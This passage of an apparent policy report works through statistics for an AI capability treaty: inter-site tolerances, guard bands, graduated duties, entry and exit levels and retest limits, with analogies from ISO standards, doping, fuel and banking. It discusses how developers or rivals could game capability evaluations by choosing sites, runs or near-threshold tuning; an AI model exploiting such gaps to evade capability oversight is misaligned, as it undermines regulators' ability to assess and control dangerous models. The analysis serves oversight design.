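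### When both sites are wrong

Two sites can get similar scores and both be wrong. ISO 5725 distinguishes precision, how close results are to each other, from trueness, how close their average is to an accepted reference value. A chemical method that fails to extract all the sulphur from a sample will give low results in every laboratory. Similarly, a scaffold that fails to bring out a model's full ability will give low scores at every site that uses it.

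Chemists can detect an error shared by every laboratory by testing a material of known composition, but nobody has an AI model with a certified ability. ISO 5725 describes a similar problem for some industrial properties, such as how easily a melted plastic flows, where the measurement method itself defines the reference value. A reference protocol defines a capability score in the same way, so comparing sites can't show whether the protocol captures what an attacker could do.

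The parties can check their test software by running a scripted agent whose correct score is known in advance. The script could submit correct solutions to 300 of the 500 tasks and wrong ones to the other 200. Any site that scored it at anything other than 60.0% would have a fault in its containers, grader or arithmetic. The check would not detect poor prompts, because the script ignores them.

### Proficiency tests for sites

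In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers of these tests. Under a treaty, the organiser could send every site an open model and use the average score from a group of experienced sites as the assigned value.

ISO 5725 has a formula for the largest acceptable difference between one laboratory's result and a reference value. If all sites have equal precision, the limit is 1.96 × √(σL² + σr²/n), or 4.0 points for nine runs. If the reference value were 58.0%, a site that reported 62.6% would fail and have to look for the cause. This assumes that the reference value has little uncertainty, which requires a fairly large group of sites.

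The organiser should disguise the model, for example by slightly retraining a known one, so that sites can't look up a published score. Each site might take a test every six months and after any major change to its computers or evaluating agent. If a site failed, its scores would stop counting until it passed again.

A host party could still work carefully in a proficiency test but not in an official one. The organiser can make this harder by presenting some proficiency tests as official cases. This will rarely be possible at the developer's own site, since its staff know their own models.

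### Scores near 0 or 100%, and time horizons

A 5.7-point tolerance makes sense for scores around 60%, but much less sense for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model fails 2% of tasks at one site and 7% at another, the 5-point gap is within the tolerance, even though the second failure rate is more than three times the first.

Scores tend to vary less between runs when they are near 0 or 100%, because few tasks have uncertain outcomes. As a rough rule, the parties could multiply the tolerance by √(p(1 − p)/0.24), where p is the average of the two scores and 0.24 is the value of p(1 − p) at 60%.

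| Average of the two scores | Scaled tolerance |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5.7 points |
| 80% | 4.7 points |
| 90% | 3.5 points |
| 95% | 2.5 points |
| 99% | 1.2 points |

Between-site variation may not shrink in the same way. If crashes ruin a random 3% of attempts at one site, a model that would otherwise score 20% loses 0.6 percentage points, while one that would score 98% loses 2.9. The rule could therefore be too strict for high scores.

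The trial should include models at several score levels so that the parties can check how the spread of results varies with the score. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021) covers how to fit a relationship between the spread and the average level. Its simplest formula is a straight line, which suits a chemical concentration but not a percentage score, because the spread of a percentage must fall to zero at both 0% and 100%. The KTH results don't establish the relationship across the whole scale, since they cover only scores between about 16% and 64%.

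The tolerance for a time horizon needs to be a ratio instead of a difference, because a two-hour gap is large for a model with a 3-hour horizon and trivial for one with a 40-hour horizon. The parties can apply the same formulas to the logarithm of the horizon and convert the result back. If the natural logarithms of sites' results have a standard deviation of 0.2, the larger result may be up to e^(2.77 × 0.2), or 1.74, times the smaller. Horizons of 9 and 15 hours would then be within tolerance, but 9 and 16 hours would not.

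METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 5 to 40 hours, but much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so two sites using the same tasks should get closer results than the interval suggests. The choice of tasks still matters for the threshold, because both sites could agree on 11 hours when a different set of tasks would have given 20.

### When to recalibrate

A tolerance applies to one edition of a test and to models similar to those in the trial. Tests can change quickly. Artificial Analysis moved its main index to Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September 2026 and now also lists version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but updated programs for checking the answers. A new checking program can change both the scores and how much they differ between sites.

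In a case like this, sites can run the new program on stored results from the old trial, as long as they kept the files it checks. This takes few resources and shows the effect of the change without adding run-to-run noise. A new scaffold or task set needs a new trial, because the models would act differently. A new generation of models also needs one if they work much longer on each task or score far outside the range of the old trial.

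The treaty could let each tolerance expire after a year unless the parties renew it. Official tests would supply some of the evidence for renewal, since each adds nine runs per site and another difference between the sites' scores. These differences shouldn't be the only evidence, because a party that kept reporting biased scores would gradually widen its own tolerance. The treaty should also name the edition of the standard it relies on. In 2022 ISO confirmed the 1994 text on limits as current, but it released a revised draft in June 2025.

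While a new trial is under way, the old tolerance could stay in force for a fixed period, perhaps six months. If it lapsed at once, a party that expected an unwelcome result could propose a small change to the test and leave everyone without an agreed tolerance.

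## Deciding whether a score is over the threshold

Two sites' scores can agree within the tolerance and still leave open which side of the threshold a model is on. Scores of 59% and 61% are well within the 5.7-point tolerance but fall on opposite sides of the 60% threshold. Scores of 66% and 73% differ by more than the tolerance, so somebody should look for an error, but both are well above the threshold. The parties therefore need a second rule that compares a score with the threshold and allows for the score's uncertainty.

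The standard guide to such decisions is JCGM 106, written by a joint committee of eight international measurement and standards bodies. The International Organization of Legal Metrology republishes the text as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), and JCGM (2023) still lists it as the part of its guidance that covers conformity. In the guide, "tolerance" means the width of the range of permitted values rather than the permitted gap between two testers' scores, so a treaty that borrows the guide's definitions should use a different term for one of them.

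### A plain cutoff and two kinds of guard band

The simplest rule is a cutoff, where the duty applies if the score is 60% or higher and otherwise doesn't. JCGM 106 calls this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of wrong decisions.

In the reference case, one site's nine-run average has a standard deviation of 2.06 points around the long-run score. A model whose long-run score is 58% will therefore reach 60% in about 17% of single-site tests, and a model at 62% will fall short just as often. A model at exactly 60% will pass about half the time. Users of a plain cutoff therefore usually limit how uncertain the measurement may be. In one of OIML's examples, an instrument passes only if its measured error is within the permitted maximum and twice the standard uncertainty of that measurement is at most a third of the maximum.

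A guard band moves the decision limit away from the threshold, which makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common. It can protect either party, depending on which way the limit moves.

Police use a guard band that protects the tested party. If a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, they need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. JCGM 106 calls this guarded rejection and says it suits cases where someone wants clear evidence before taking a negative action.

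Guarded acceptance protects everyone except the party being tested. Under ISO 14253-1, a standard for inspecting manufactured parts, the default is to accept a part only if its measurement is inside the permitted range by at least two standard uncertainties. The chance of accepting a bad part is then at most 2.3%.

In a treaty, "accepting" a model means not imposing the duty on it. The next table shows how often a single-site test would impose the duty in the reference case, with guard bands set at 95% confidence.

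| Long-run score | Plain cutoff: duty from 60% | Protecting the tested party: duty from 63.4% | Protecting everyone else: duty above 56.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1% | Under 0.1% | 22% |
| 58% | 17% | 0.4% | 75% |
| 60% | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 62% | 83% | 25% | 99.6% |
| 65% | 99% | 78% | Over 99.9% |

Either guard band causes frequent errors near the threshold. One that protects the tested party lets a model at 62% avoid the duty three times out of four, and one that protects everyone else imposes the duty on a model at 58% just as often.

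### What the reference case decides

The parties can also use both guard bands at once. A score above the upper limit means "over", one below the lower limit means "under", and the scores between them form an undecided zone. The limits are

threshold ± z × u

where u is the standard deviation of the score and z depends on the confidence the parties want. At 95% confidence in one direction, z is 1.64. For one site, the band is 1.64 × 2.06, or 3.4 points, so the site can declare a model "over" only from 63.4% and "under" only up to 56.6%. Neither the host party's 57.0% nor the inspectorate's 62.0% is enough.

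Their scores are within tolerance, so the parties can average them. The average of two sites' scores has a standard deviation of 2.06/√2, or 1.46 points, which narrows the undecided zone to between 57.6% and 62.4%. Their average, 59.5%, is still inside that zone. If the parties know nothing else about the model, there is about a 37% chance that its long-run score is 60% or more.

| Confidence required | Undecided zone for one site | Undecided zone for the average of two |
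|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58.3 to 61.7% | 58.8 to 61.2% |
| 90% | 57.4 to 62.6% | 58.1 to 61.9% |
| 95% | 56.6 to 63.4% | 57.6 to 62.4% |
| 99% | 55.2 to 64.8% | 56.6 to 63.4% |

At 80% confidence, the host party could use its score to declare the model "under" the threshold while the inspectorate used its own score to declare it "over", and both would have followed the rule. At 90%, only the host party could declare a result. The treaty should therefore say that when two valid scores agree within tolerance, only their average counts.

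These zones also assume that the parties know the standard deviations. JCGM 106 shows how to allow for an estimate from a small trial. In its example, a laboratory tests animals for the steroid nandrolone, where the threshold is 2.00 µg/L. It measures ten prepared samples and finds a standard deviation of 0.20 µg/L. It multiplies this by 1.83, the value from Student's t-distribution for ten results, instead of 1.64, and treats a sample as suspect from 2.37 µg/L. If the spread in the reference case came from ten sites, the same correction would widen a single site's undecided zone to 56.2% to 63.8%. If it came from three sites, the zone would run from 54% to 66%.

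As with the tolerance, extra runs would barely narrow the zone, but averaging results from four independent sites would reduce it to 58.3–61.7%. Even then, a model whose true score is exactly 60% would land inside the zone 90% of the time, so a treaty can't assume undecided results will be rare and has to specify which obligations apply until the result is settled.

JCGM 106 also assumes that testers have already corrected for all known systematic errors, so a guard band does not protect against a scaffold that lowers every site's score.

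### Doping tests: a margin in the athlete's favour

Salbutamol is an asthma drug that athletes may inhale up to a maximum dose. Some people suspect that high doses build muscle, so the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) restricts it, and laboratories check for excessive use by measuring its concentration in urine. In a 2018 statement, WADA gave the threshold as 1,000 ng/mL and the decision limit as 1,200 ng/mL. A laboratory reports an adverse finding only if the concentration is above the decision limit.

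WADA bases the margin on the largest uncertainty it permits any laboratory to have, so athletes face the same limit whichever laboratory tests their samples. A treaty could do the same by calculating its guard bands from the same trial of sites as its tolerance.

The two salbutamol figures date from 2018, so anyone citing them in a treaty should check them against the rules in force. German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* refers to a technical document, TD2022DL, in a version marked 1 January 2026. WADA's revised general rules for laboratories, the *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027.

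Changes to the limits can also favour the athlete. According to Barroso's slides on the 2021 laboratory standard, laboratories must apply a newly approved technical document before its official start date if doing so helps the athlete, for example by raising a decision limit. This makes sense when a positive result may lead to punishment. The same rule would be riskier in an AI treaty, because a host party that expected an unwelcome score would have a reason to push for a higher limit while its model was being tested.

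The margin covers errors in measuring salbutamol in urine, but the rule is meant to limit how much an athlete inhales. WADA (2018) accepted that a sample from the cyclist Christopher Froome was not an adverse finding, although it exceeded 1,200 ng/mL, because the result could have come from a permitted dose. Medical Xpress' *Study points to the futility of urine tests for salbutamol doping* (2018) describes research that found concentrations vary too much for a single urine sample to reveal the dose. The threshold leads to some false accusations, and many violations go unnoticed.

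AI scores have the same weakness, since a wider guard band would do nothing to show how much a model helps a real attacker.

### Fuel: different limits for supplier and recipient

Under ISO 4259, the petroleum standard, each side in a fuel trade has its own limit. ISO published a new edition of the relevant part in June 2026. The details here follow the February 2025 draft of that edition.

When a fuel specification sets a maximum, ISO advises a supplier with a single test result to be confident that the fuel complies only when the result is at least 0.59R below the maximum, where R is the reproducibility limit. A recipient with a single result should only be confident that the fuel fails if the result is more than 0.59R above the maximum. Since R is 2.77 standard deviations, 0.59R is 1.64 standard deviations, the same 95% guard band as before.

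These limits are guidance, so a supplier may release fuel that passes by less than 0.59R, but it then takes a larger risk that the recipient's test will fail. The equivalent advice to a developer would be to treat its model as clearly below the threshold only if its own nine-run average is 56.6% or less. If the average is 57.0%, another site may well find the model over the threshold.

ISO gives the example of a dispute about petrol that must have an octane number of at least 95.0. R is 0.7, so the guard band is about 0.4. The supplier measures 95.1 and the recipient 94.7. Neither result is conclusive, and the two are close enough to average, which gives 94.9. If the recipient still objects, both laboratories discard their results and test at least three more times. Their new averages are 95.07 and 94.90. The overall average is 94.985, which ISO rounds to 95.0, so the petrol passes.

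A treaty also needs a rule for rounding, because rounding can decide whether a score reaches the threshold. A score of 59.95% is below a 60% threshold but becomes 60.0% when rounded to one decimal place, and the 59.5% in the reference case would become 60% if the parties rounded to whole numbers. It is safest to compare the unrounded count of solved tasks with the threshold.

The fuel system also avoids leaving a case undecided for ever. Each side uses the guard bands while it has only its own result. If the dispute reaches a neutral third laboratory, the parties compare an average of the laboratories' results with the specification, without a guard band.

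When a supplier's batches keep failing by small amounts, ISO regards five failures in a row as compelling evidence that at least one batch is bad, because five batches exactly at the limit would all fail by chance only about 3% of the time. An inspectorate could apply the same argument to a developer's models, but it would first have to rule out a steady bias between its site and the developer's, which could also put five models in a row slightly over the threshold.

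An annex to the standard uses a single number, the "degree of criticality", to set how much of the doubt each party bears. It is the largest acceptable chance that a product exactly at the limit will pass, and the parties agree on it in advance as part of the specification. ISO recommends keeping it between 5% and 95%. A value below 50% favours the recipient, and a higher one favours the supplier.

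Translated to the reference case, it is the chance that a model with a long-run score of exactly 60% escapes the duty:

| Chance of escaping at exactly 60% | Duty applies if one site's score is above | Duty applies if the average of two is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56.6% | 57.6% |
| 20% | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 80% | 61.7% | 61.2% |
| 95% | 63.4% | 62.4% |

This rule has no undecided zone. The average of 59.5% triggers the duty if the agreed number is below about 37%, so it does at 20% but not at 50%.

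### Who should bear the doubt over an AI model

JCGM 106 leaves the choice of decision limits to policy, because it depends on how much harm wrong decisions do. If missing a model that is over the threshold does k times as much harm as imposing a needless duty, the duty should apply whenever the chance that the model is over exceeds 1/(1 + k). Requiring 95% certainty before imposing a duty therefore makes sense only if a needless duty is 19 times as bad as a missed model, and requiring 95% certainty before releasing a model from the duty implies the reverse ratio. In the reference case, where the chance of being over is 37%, the duty should apply if a missed model is at least 1.7 times as bad as a needless duty.

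The main reason to decide uncertain cases against the developer is that missing a model that is over the threshold may harm people in many countries who had no say in its release. A few weeks of extra security work is minor by comparison. The developer also knows its model best, so it can do the most to reduce the uncertainty, and it would have less reason to help if uncertain cases went in its favour. A guard band that protects the developer would let the host party gain from sloppy testing standards, because raising the between-site standard deviation from 2.0 to 4.0 points would move the limit from 63.4% to 66.6%.

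Under the opposite rule, rivals would gain from imprecise tests, because the same increase in uncertainty would lower the limit from 56.6% to 53.4%. A government that wanted to slow a competitor could then resist improvements to the test, which is one argument for protecting the tested party.

The need for consent is a stronger consideration. A state that hosts a leading developer can refuse to join the treaty or withdraw from it, and without such states the treaty would cover few of the models that matter. Under the rule that best protects everyone else, a single-site score of 57.0% would trigger the duty even though the model has about a 93% chance of being below the threshold. A government would struggle to defend that at home, particularly if a rival's test had produced the score. If other countries doubted a false accusation, they might also be less willing to believe the inspectorate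 in a later, clearer case.

The comparison with doping is weaker than it looks, though. An adverse finding suggests that an athlete broke a rule, and it may end their career. A developer whose model scores over 60% hasn't broken any rule. The duty to report and secure the model is more like a fire code that applies to buildings above a certain height. But a party that accuses a developer of hiding a model or deliberately lowering its score should have to provide strong evidence.

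Confusing a model at 61% with one at 59% does little harm, because the first is probably only slightly more dangerous than the second, which the parties have already decided to leave alone. Protecting the tested party does more serious harm further above the threshold. A model at 65% would still escape the duty in 22% of single-site tests, compared with only 1% under a plain cutoff.

These considerations favour a slightly cautious rule for reporting and security duties, such as one that gives a model whose true score is exactly 60% a 20% chance of escaping the duty. The cut-off would then be 58.8%, so the duty would apply in the reference case, where the measured score is 59.5%. For penalties, or for an order to stop using a model, the parties could reasonably demand 95% confidence that the model's true score is over the threshold. States would probably accept light duties in doubtful cases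 more readily if the same treaty protected them from heavy ones.

### Why not set the threshold lower?

Instead of using a guard band, the parties could choose a lower threshold. If they want to catch nearly every model at 60%, they can write 56.6% into the treaty and use a plain cutoff. For one site with nine runs, this gives the same decisions as a 60% threshold with a guard band meant to avoid missing such models. A plain cutoff is also easier to explain, and the parties don't have to argue about standard deviations during a dispute.

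Lowering the cutoff to 56.6% doesn't make cases near the limit any easier to decide. A model with a long-run score of 56.6% would now have a 50% chance of triggering the duty, and two sites could get 54% and 59%, on opposite sides of the new cutoff, just as easily as they could get 57% and 62%, on opposite sides of the old one. The lower cutoff also imposes the duty on more models that are below 60%. Suppose that sites test 100 models once each, and that the models' long-run scores are spread evenly between 50% and 70%. A cutoff of 60% would wrongly impose the duty on about four models and wrongly miss another four. A cutoff of 56.6% would almost eliminate the misses, but about 17 models below 60% would get the duty.

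A fixed lower number also stays the same when the test improves. If better site specifications halved the between-site standard deviation, the guard band for one site would shrink from 3.4 points to 1.8, and the limit would rise from 56.6% to 58.2%. For the average of two sites, it would rise to 58.7%. But if the treaty text said 56.6%, a model scoring between 56.6% and 58.2% at one site would still count as over the limit until the parties agreed to amend it, even though the remaining uncertainty no longer justified a limit that low.

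People may also forget why the threshold was set low. A host party could later argue that no state should face a duty without 95% confidence, and ask for a guard band on top of the treaty's threshold. Adding 3.4 points to 56.6% would bring the limit back to 60% and undo the original caution. Conversely, if the parties have already lowered the threshold because the protocol misses some of a model's ability, lowering it again for measurement error may go further than anyone intended.

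Lowering the threshold is right if the parties conclude that models at 57% are dangerous enough to need the duty. To allow for measurement error, they would do better to follow WADA's practice of publishing the threshold and the decision limits separately. The treaty would set the threshold at 60%. A technical annex would give the decision limits for one site and for two, the agreed chance that a model at the threshold escapes the duty, and a date for recalculating the limits.

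## Graduated obligations and separate levels for entry and exit

If the parties use a single decision limit, however carefully chosen, a fraction of a point in a 500-task test can take a developer from no duties to all of them, and the next test may reverse that. The parties can make these changes less abrupt by increasing obligations in steps with the score. They can also use hysteresis, which means setting a higher level for entering a status than for leaving it. A thermostat with hysteresis might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, so the boiler doesn't start and stop every few minutes.

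### A ladder for the reference case

The starting levels below are the decision limits from the previous section. With these levels, a model whose long-run score is exactly 60% has a 5%, 20% and 95% chance of avoiding the first, second and third steps respectively.

| Step | What the developer must do | Starts at, for one site's score | Starts at, for the average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Report the score and the test configuration to the inspectorate within 14 days | 56.6% | 57.6% |
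| Tighter security | Protect the model's weights against theft and have the model tested every three months instead of once a year | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Full restrictions | Keep the model inside the company until the inspectorate approves its safeguards | 63.4% | 62.4% |

In the reference case, the average score of 59.5% triggers notification and tighter security. The host party's 57.0% alone would have triggered only notification, while the inspectorate's 62.0% would have triggered both. The two sides therefore disagree about security measures and extra tests, but no longer about whether the company may sell its model.

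Tests are quarterly because developers keep updating their models. If new versions gain one percentage point a month, a model can climb from 58.3% to 63.4% in about five months, and an annual test might not detect the change until long after full restrictions should have begun. At $45,000 per test, four tests a year would cost a site $180,000.

Graduated obligations make changes of status smaller but only slightly less frequent. If a model's true score is exactly 60%, 5% of single-site tests would lead to no duty, 15% to notification alone, 75% to tighter security and 5% to full restrictions. Two sites would place the model at different levels about 41% of the time, compared with 50% under a single cutoff.

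### Different levels for entering and leaving

Suppose a different site tests this model every three months. With a single cutoff at 60%, each score is equally likely to fall above or below it, so the model's status changes about twice a year. If the duty instead begins only at 63.4% and ends only below 56.6%, each test has a 5% chance of changing the model's status, whether or not the duty already applies. The status then changes about once in five years.

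The parties can choose how much stability they want by changing the gap between the two levels. The next table gives the worst case, a model whose long-run score is exactly halfway between the two levels.

| Gap between entry and exit | Tests that change the model's status |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 2 points | 31% |
| 4 points | 17% |
| 6.8 points | 5% |
| 9.6 points | 1% |

A wide gap also delays changes that ought to happen. If a new version raises a model's long-run score from 55% to 62%, the model has a 25% chance of scoring above 63.4% on each test, so the duty will begin after four tests on average. A developer that brings its model down to 58% will wait just as long, on average, for the duty to end.

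The ladder reduces the harm from late entry, because a model at 62% has a 96% chance of triggering tighter security at its first test. Full restrictions could therefore use the 6.8-point gap, while tighter security could begin at 58.3% and end below 54.3%. This 4-point gap allows more switching, but adding or removing a few security measures disrupts a company less than withdrawing a product. Notification needs no exit level because it is a single report.

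Hysteresis also treats models with the same score differently. If two models both score 60%, one may be under full restrictions because an earlier version scored 64%, while the other is not. The restricted model's developer could fairly complain. The parties can limit the unfairness by letting a developer pay for extra tests at other sites and using the average of all the results for that version as its score.

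### When the same site repeats the test

These calculations assume a new site for each test. If one site does every test, its bias stays the same and only the run-to-run variation remains, which is 0.5 points for a nine-run average.

With a plain cutoff, the status of the 60% model would then change between consecutive tests about 11% of the time instead of 50%. This is mostly because the site repeats its own error, so the steadier status doesn't mean the result is more accurate. Half of all sites would usually put the model over the threshold and half under it.

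Separate entry and exit levels can make such an error permanent. A site whose scores run 4 points high would score the model at about 64% and would probably impose full restrictions at the first test. It would then almost never report a score below 56.6%, however often it retested the same version.

Alternating tests between two sites causes the opposite problem. If the host party kept getting about 57% and the inspectorate about 62%, a single cutoff between those scores would switch the duty on and off at almost every test. With an entry level of 63.4% and an exit level of 56.6%, most of these tests would not change the model's status. The treaty should rotate official tests among several sites, and the site that tests a model for exit should not be the one whose score led to entry.

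### Carbon allowances and bank capital

Existing law contains both separate trigger levels and obligations that grow in steps, though neither example below involves AI.

In the EU's carbon market, companies must surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2015/1814* (2015) created a reserve to correct large surpluses and shortages of allowances, and it began taking them in in 2019. According to the explainer *EU ETS Market Stability Reserve (MSR)*, the reserve absorbs allowances when more than 833 million are in circulation, releases them when fewer than 400 million are, and does neither between those levels. Ordinary fluctuations won't switch the reserve from absorbing to releasing, because the number in circulation would first have to fall by more than half.

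The two levels trigger opposite actions, which makes this a looser precedent than the hysteresis described above. An intake doesn't continue just because it happened the year before, so the intake can switch on and off if the number of allowances in circulation hovers around 833 million. The EU also made the jump at that level larger by doubling the share of circulating allowances that goes into the reserve from 12% to 24%. The European Parliament notes that a 2023 decision keeps this rate, with a minimum intake of 200 million, until the end of 2030. Since 24% of 833 million is almost exactly 200 million, auctions would lose 200 million allowances if circulation were just above the level and none if it were just below. Another 2023 amendment, Directive (EU) 2023/959, smoothed this jump.

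An AI treaty could make some of its duties increase gradually in the same way. For example, as a score rises from 58.3% to 63.4%, the time between tests could shrink steadily from 90 days to 30. One more solved task would then shorten the interval by only two or three days, too little to justify a legal dispute.

International banking rules provide a precedent for the steps. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, in the version that takes effect in January 2027, describes a capital conservation buffer on top of the minimum capital requirement. The Committee requires a bank's highest-quality capital, mainly shares and retained profits, to be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The buffer adds another 2.5%, so a bank at 6.9% meets the minimum but faces limits on how much of its earnings it can distribute, for instance as dividends. The limits depend on which quarter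 of the buffer the bank is in, and the Committee describes them as minimal at the top.

Under the Basel rules, a bank leaves each quarter of the capital buffer at the same ratio at which it enters, so the obligations are graduated but there is no gap between the entry and exit levels. A treaty needs that gap more than the Basel rules do, because an AI score can jump by two points when a different office calculates it, while a capital ratio comes from a bank's accounts and doesn't.

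### How developers act when they are unsure

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* surveys the policies of 12 AI companies and finds that most already define capability thresholds, or dangerous levels of ability, and compare test results with them. The thresholds are usually described in words, so a company often has to act before it knows whether a model has reached one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical. In June 2025 the company announced stronger safeguards when its models were approaching High in biology but none had reached it. It later said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it "treated as" High in that field. Treating a model as High commits the company to the safeguards even without proof that the model has reached that level.

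OpenAI went through a similar process with GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary.

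OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the definition. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. It built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI planned to release Astra but to limit its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

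OpenAI thus imposed controls 25 days before it reached a conclusion. It paused work because protections were missing and prepared a release once it considered the protections sufficient, so the controls didn't simply get stricter as the evidence grew. A treaty could likewise impose a few temporary duties that end when a developer proves its safeguards work, even if the score stays high.

Precaution has drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity.

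"Cannot rule out" works as a standard inside one company, which bears much of the burden of being too cautious. Between states it would be too easy to abuse, because a rival could always claim that it can't rule something out. The treaty needs a number instead, such as the 95%-confidence limit of 56.6% at which notification begins.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection, and sets alert thresholds below them. An alert threshold should warn the company that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two is a safety buffer, which has to cover progress between tests as well as measurement error. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or change the alert threshold.

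Since April 2026 the framework has also included Tracked Capability Levels, which apply to significant risks at a lower level of ability and call for proportionate measures. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as risks from automated AI research and misaligned models, but not yet hacking or manipulation.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses it and draws up a response plan. If the company finds the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Moving the threshold is reasonable for an internal warning, but a treaty party shouldn't be able to move a limit after its own model has crossed it. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with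 little outside accountability.

Company frameworks also change too often for a treaty to refer to them without naming a version. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own.

Developers have also begun to propose shared safety requirements that rise with capability. OpenAI's 30 November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of several capability thresholds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes pacing the frontier among five principles for legislation. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei wants the law to stop companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems unless they meet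 matching safety standards.

Thresholds for graduated obligations are hard to set. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the link between models' abilities and log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error. OpenAI saw major abilities in hacking and mathematics emerge below 0.8. Pachocki expects more to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7, but says the company doesn't know what they will be. A treaty that used this measure would have to set its thresholds before anyone knew which dangers they corresponded to.

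### More edges and more bargaining

The ladder replaces one edge with three, and exit levels add two more, so the parties have five places to disagree instead of one. There would probably be more disputes, but most would have less at stake. Suppose notification costs a developer 1 unit, tighter security another 19 and full restrictions another 80. A plain cutoff would put all 100 units at stake. Under the ladder, the most expensive edge still accounts for 80, so the parties should expect serious disputes there and could reserve their slower and costlier procedures for it.

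The parties might also bargain over models in the middle. A host government might offer a few extra security measures in return for a lower classification, or a rival might demand trade concessions before it accepts an exit. The duties for each step should therefore be in the treaty's annex and apply automatically. The inspectorate could decide practical details, such as the date of the next test, but not which step applies. The retest rules should cover what happens while a party waits for a retest.

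Even when obligations increase automatically in steps, a developer has a reason to stop tuning a model just below a threshold. A single score of 63% would not prove that a developer had done this, but the inspectorate could check many models for an unusual number of scores just under 63.4%.

An early step can also become the threshold that matters in practice. Customers, insurers or national regulators may treat notification as an official finding that a model is dangerous, and developers may then do whatever they can to stay below 56.6%. The Basel Committee has dealt with a similar misunderstanding about its capital buffers, which it says are not minimum requirements. It rejects a reading of its rules under which some banks could distribute an amount equal to only 0.01% of their risk-weighted assets, and it expects banks to let their capital fall into the buffer when necessary.

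A treaty could say the same about notification, although that may not persuade an insurer. Keeping notifications confidential and requiring them often enough that they seem routine would help more. The parties could, for instance, ask for a report on every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever its score. If everyone still treated 56.6% as the threshold, the parties would in effect have lowered it without deciding to.

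### Weights that are already public

An exit level makes sense only if the developer still controls the model. If the weights have been published or stolen, others may have copies, and a lower score for the next version does not affect those copies. Later tests of the old version are also more likely to raise its score than to lower it, because people keep finding better prompts and tools.

The treaty should therefore apply exit levels only to versions whose weights the developer still holds. Publishing weights is irreversible, so it also needs a stricter test beforehand. The parties could allow it only if they are 95% confident that the model is below the threshold, which requires a score of at most 56.6% from one site or an average of at most 57.6% from two. With a score of 59.5%, the developer in the reference case could keep selling access to its model but could not publish the weights.

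Google DeepMind's framework is more permissive. It allows weaker security for the weights if the company judges that the benefits of releasing them outweigh the risks. It also allows the company to consider what other public models can already do, since releasing one more may add little danger. That is a reasonable ground for ending some duties even when a model's score hasn't changed. In a treaty, however, each developer could point to the others' releases until nobody had any duties left. The parties should decide such exits together for a whole class of models, and only after reviewing how well defenders can cope with what is already available.

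## Retest rights and rules

A party that gets an unwelcome score will usually want another test. It may have good reason, since test sites make mistakes and scores vary even when tests are run carefully. But if it can repeat the test until it likes the result, the threshold no longer constrains it. The treaty therefore has to limit retests and specify in advance how their results count.

### How repeated tests defeat a threshold

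In the reference case, a developer whose model has a long-run score of 63.4% has a 5% chance of avoiding the duty on any one test at one site with a plain 60% cutoff. If one such result is enough, the developer's chance of avoiding the duty within n independent tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Repeated testing helps a rival just as much if it wants to impose the duty on a model with a long-run score of 56.6%.

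The tests are independent only if each takes place at a new site. If a single site repeats its nine-run test ten times, its bias stays the same, so the chance of at least one pass rises only to about 10%. A developer gains much more from choosing among sites than from repeating the test at one site. Choosing among single runs also helps a little. In one set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the lowest of ten runs was 2.6 points below the average.

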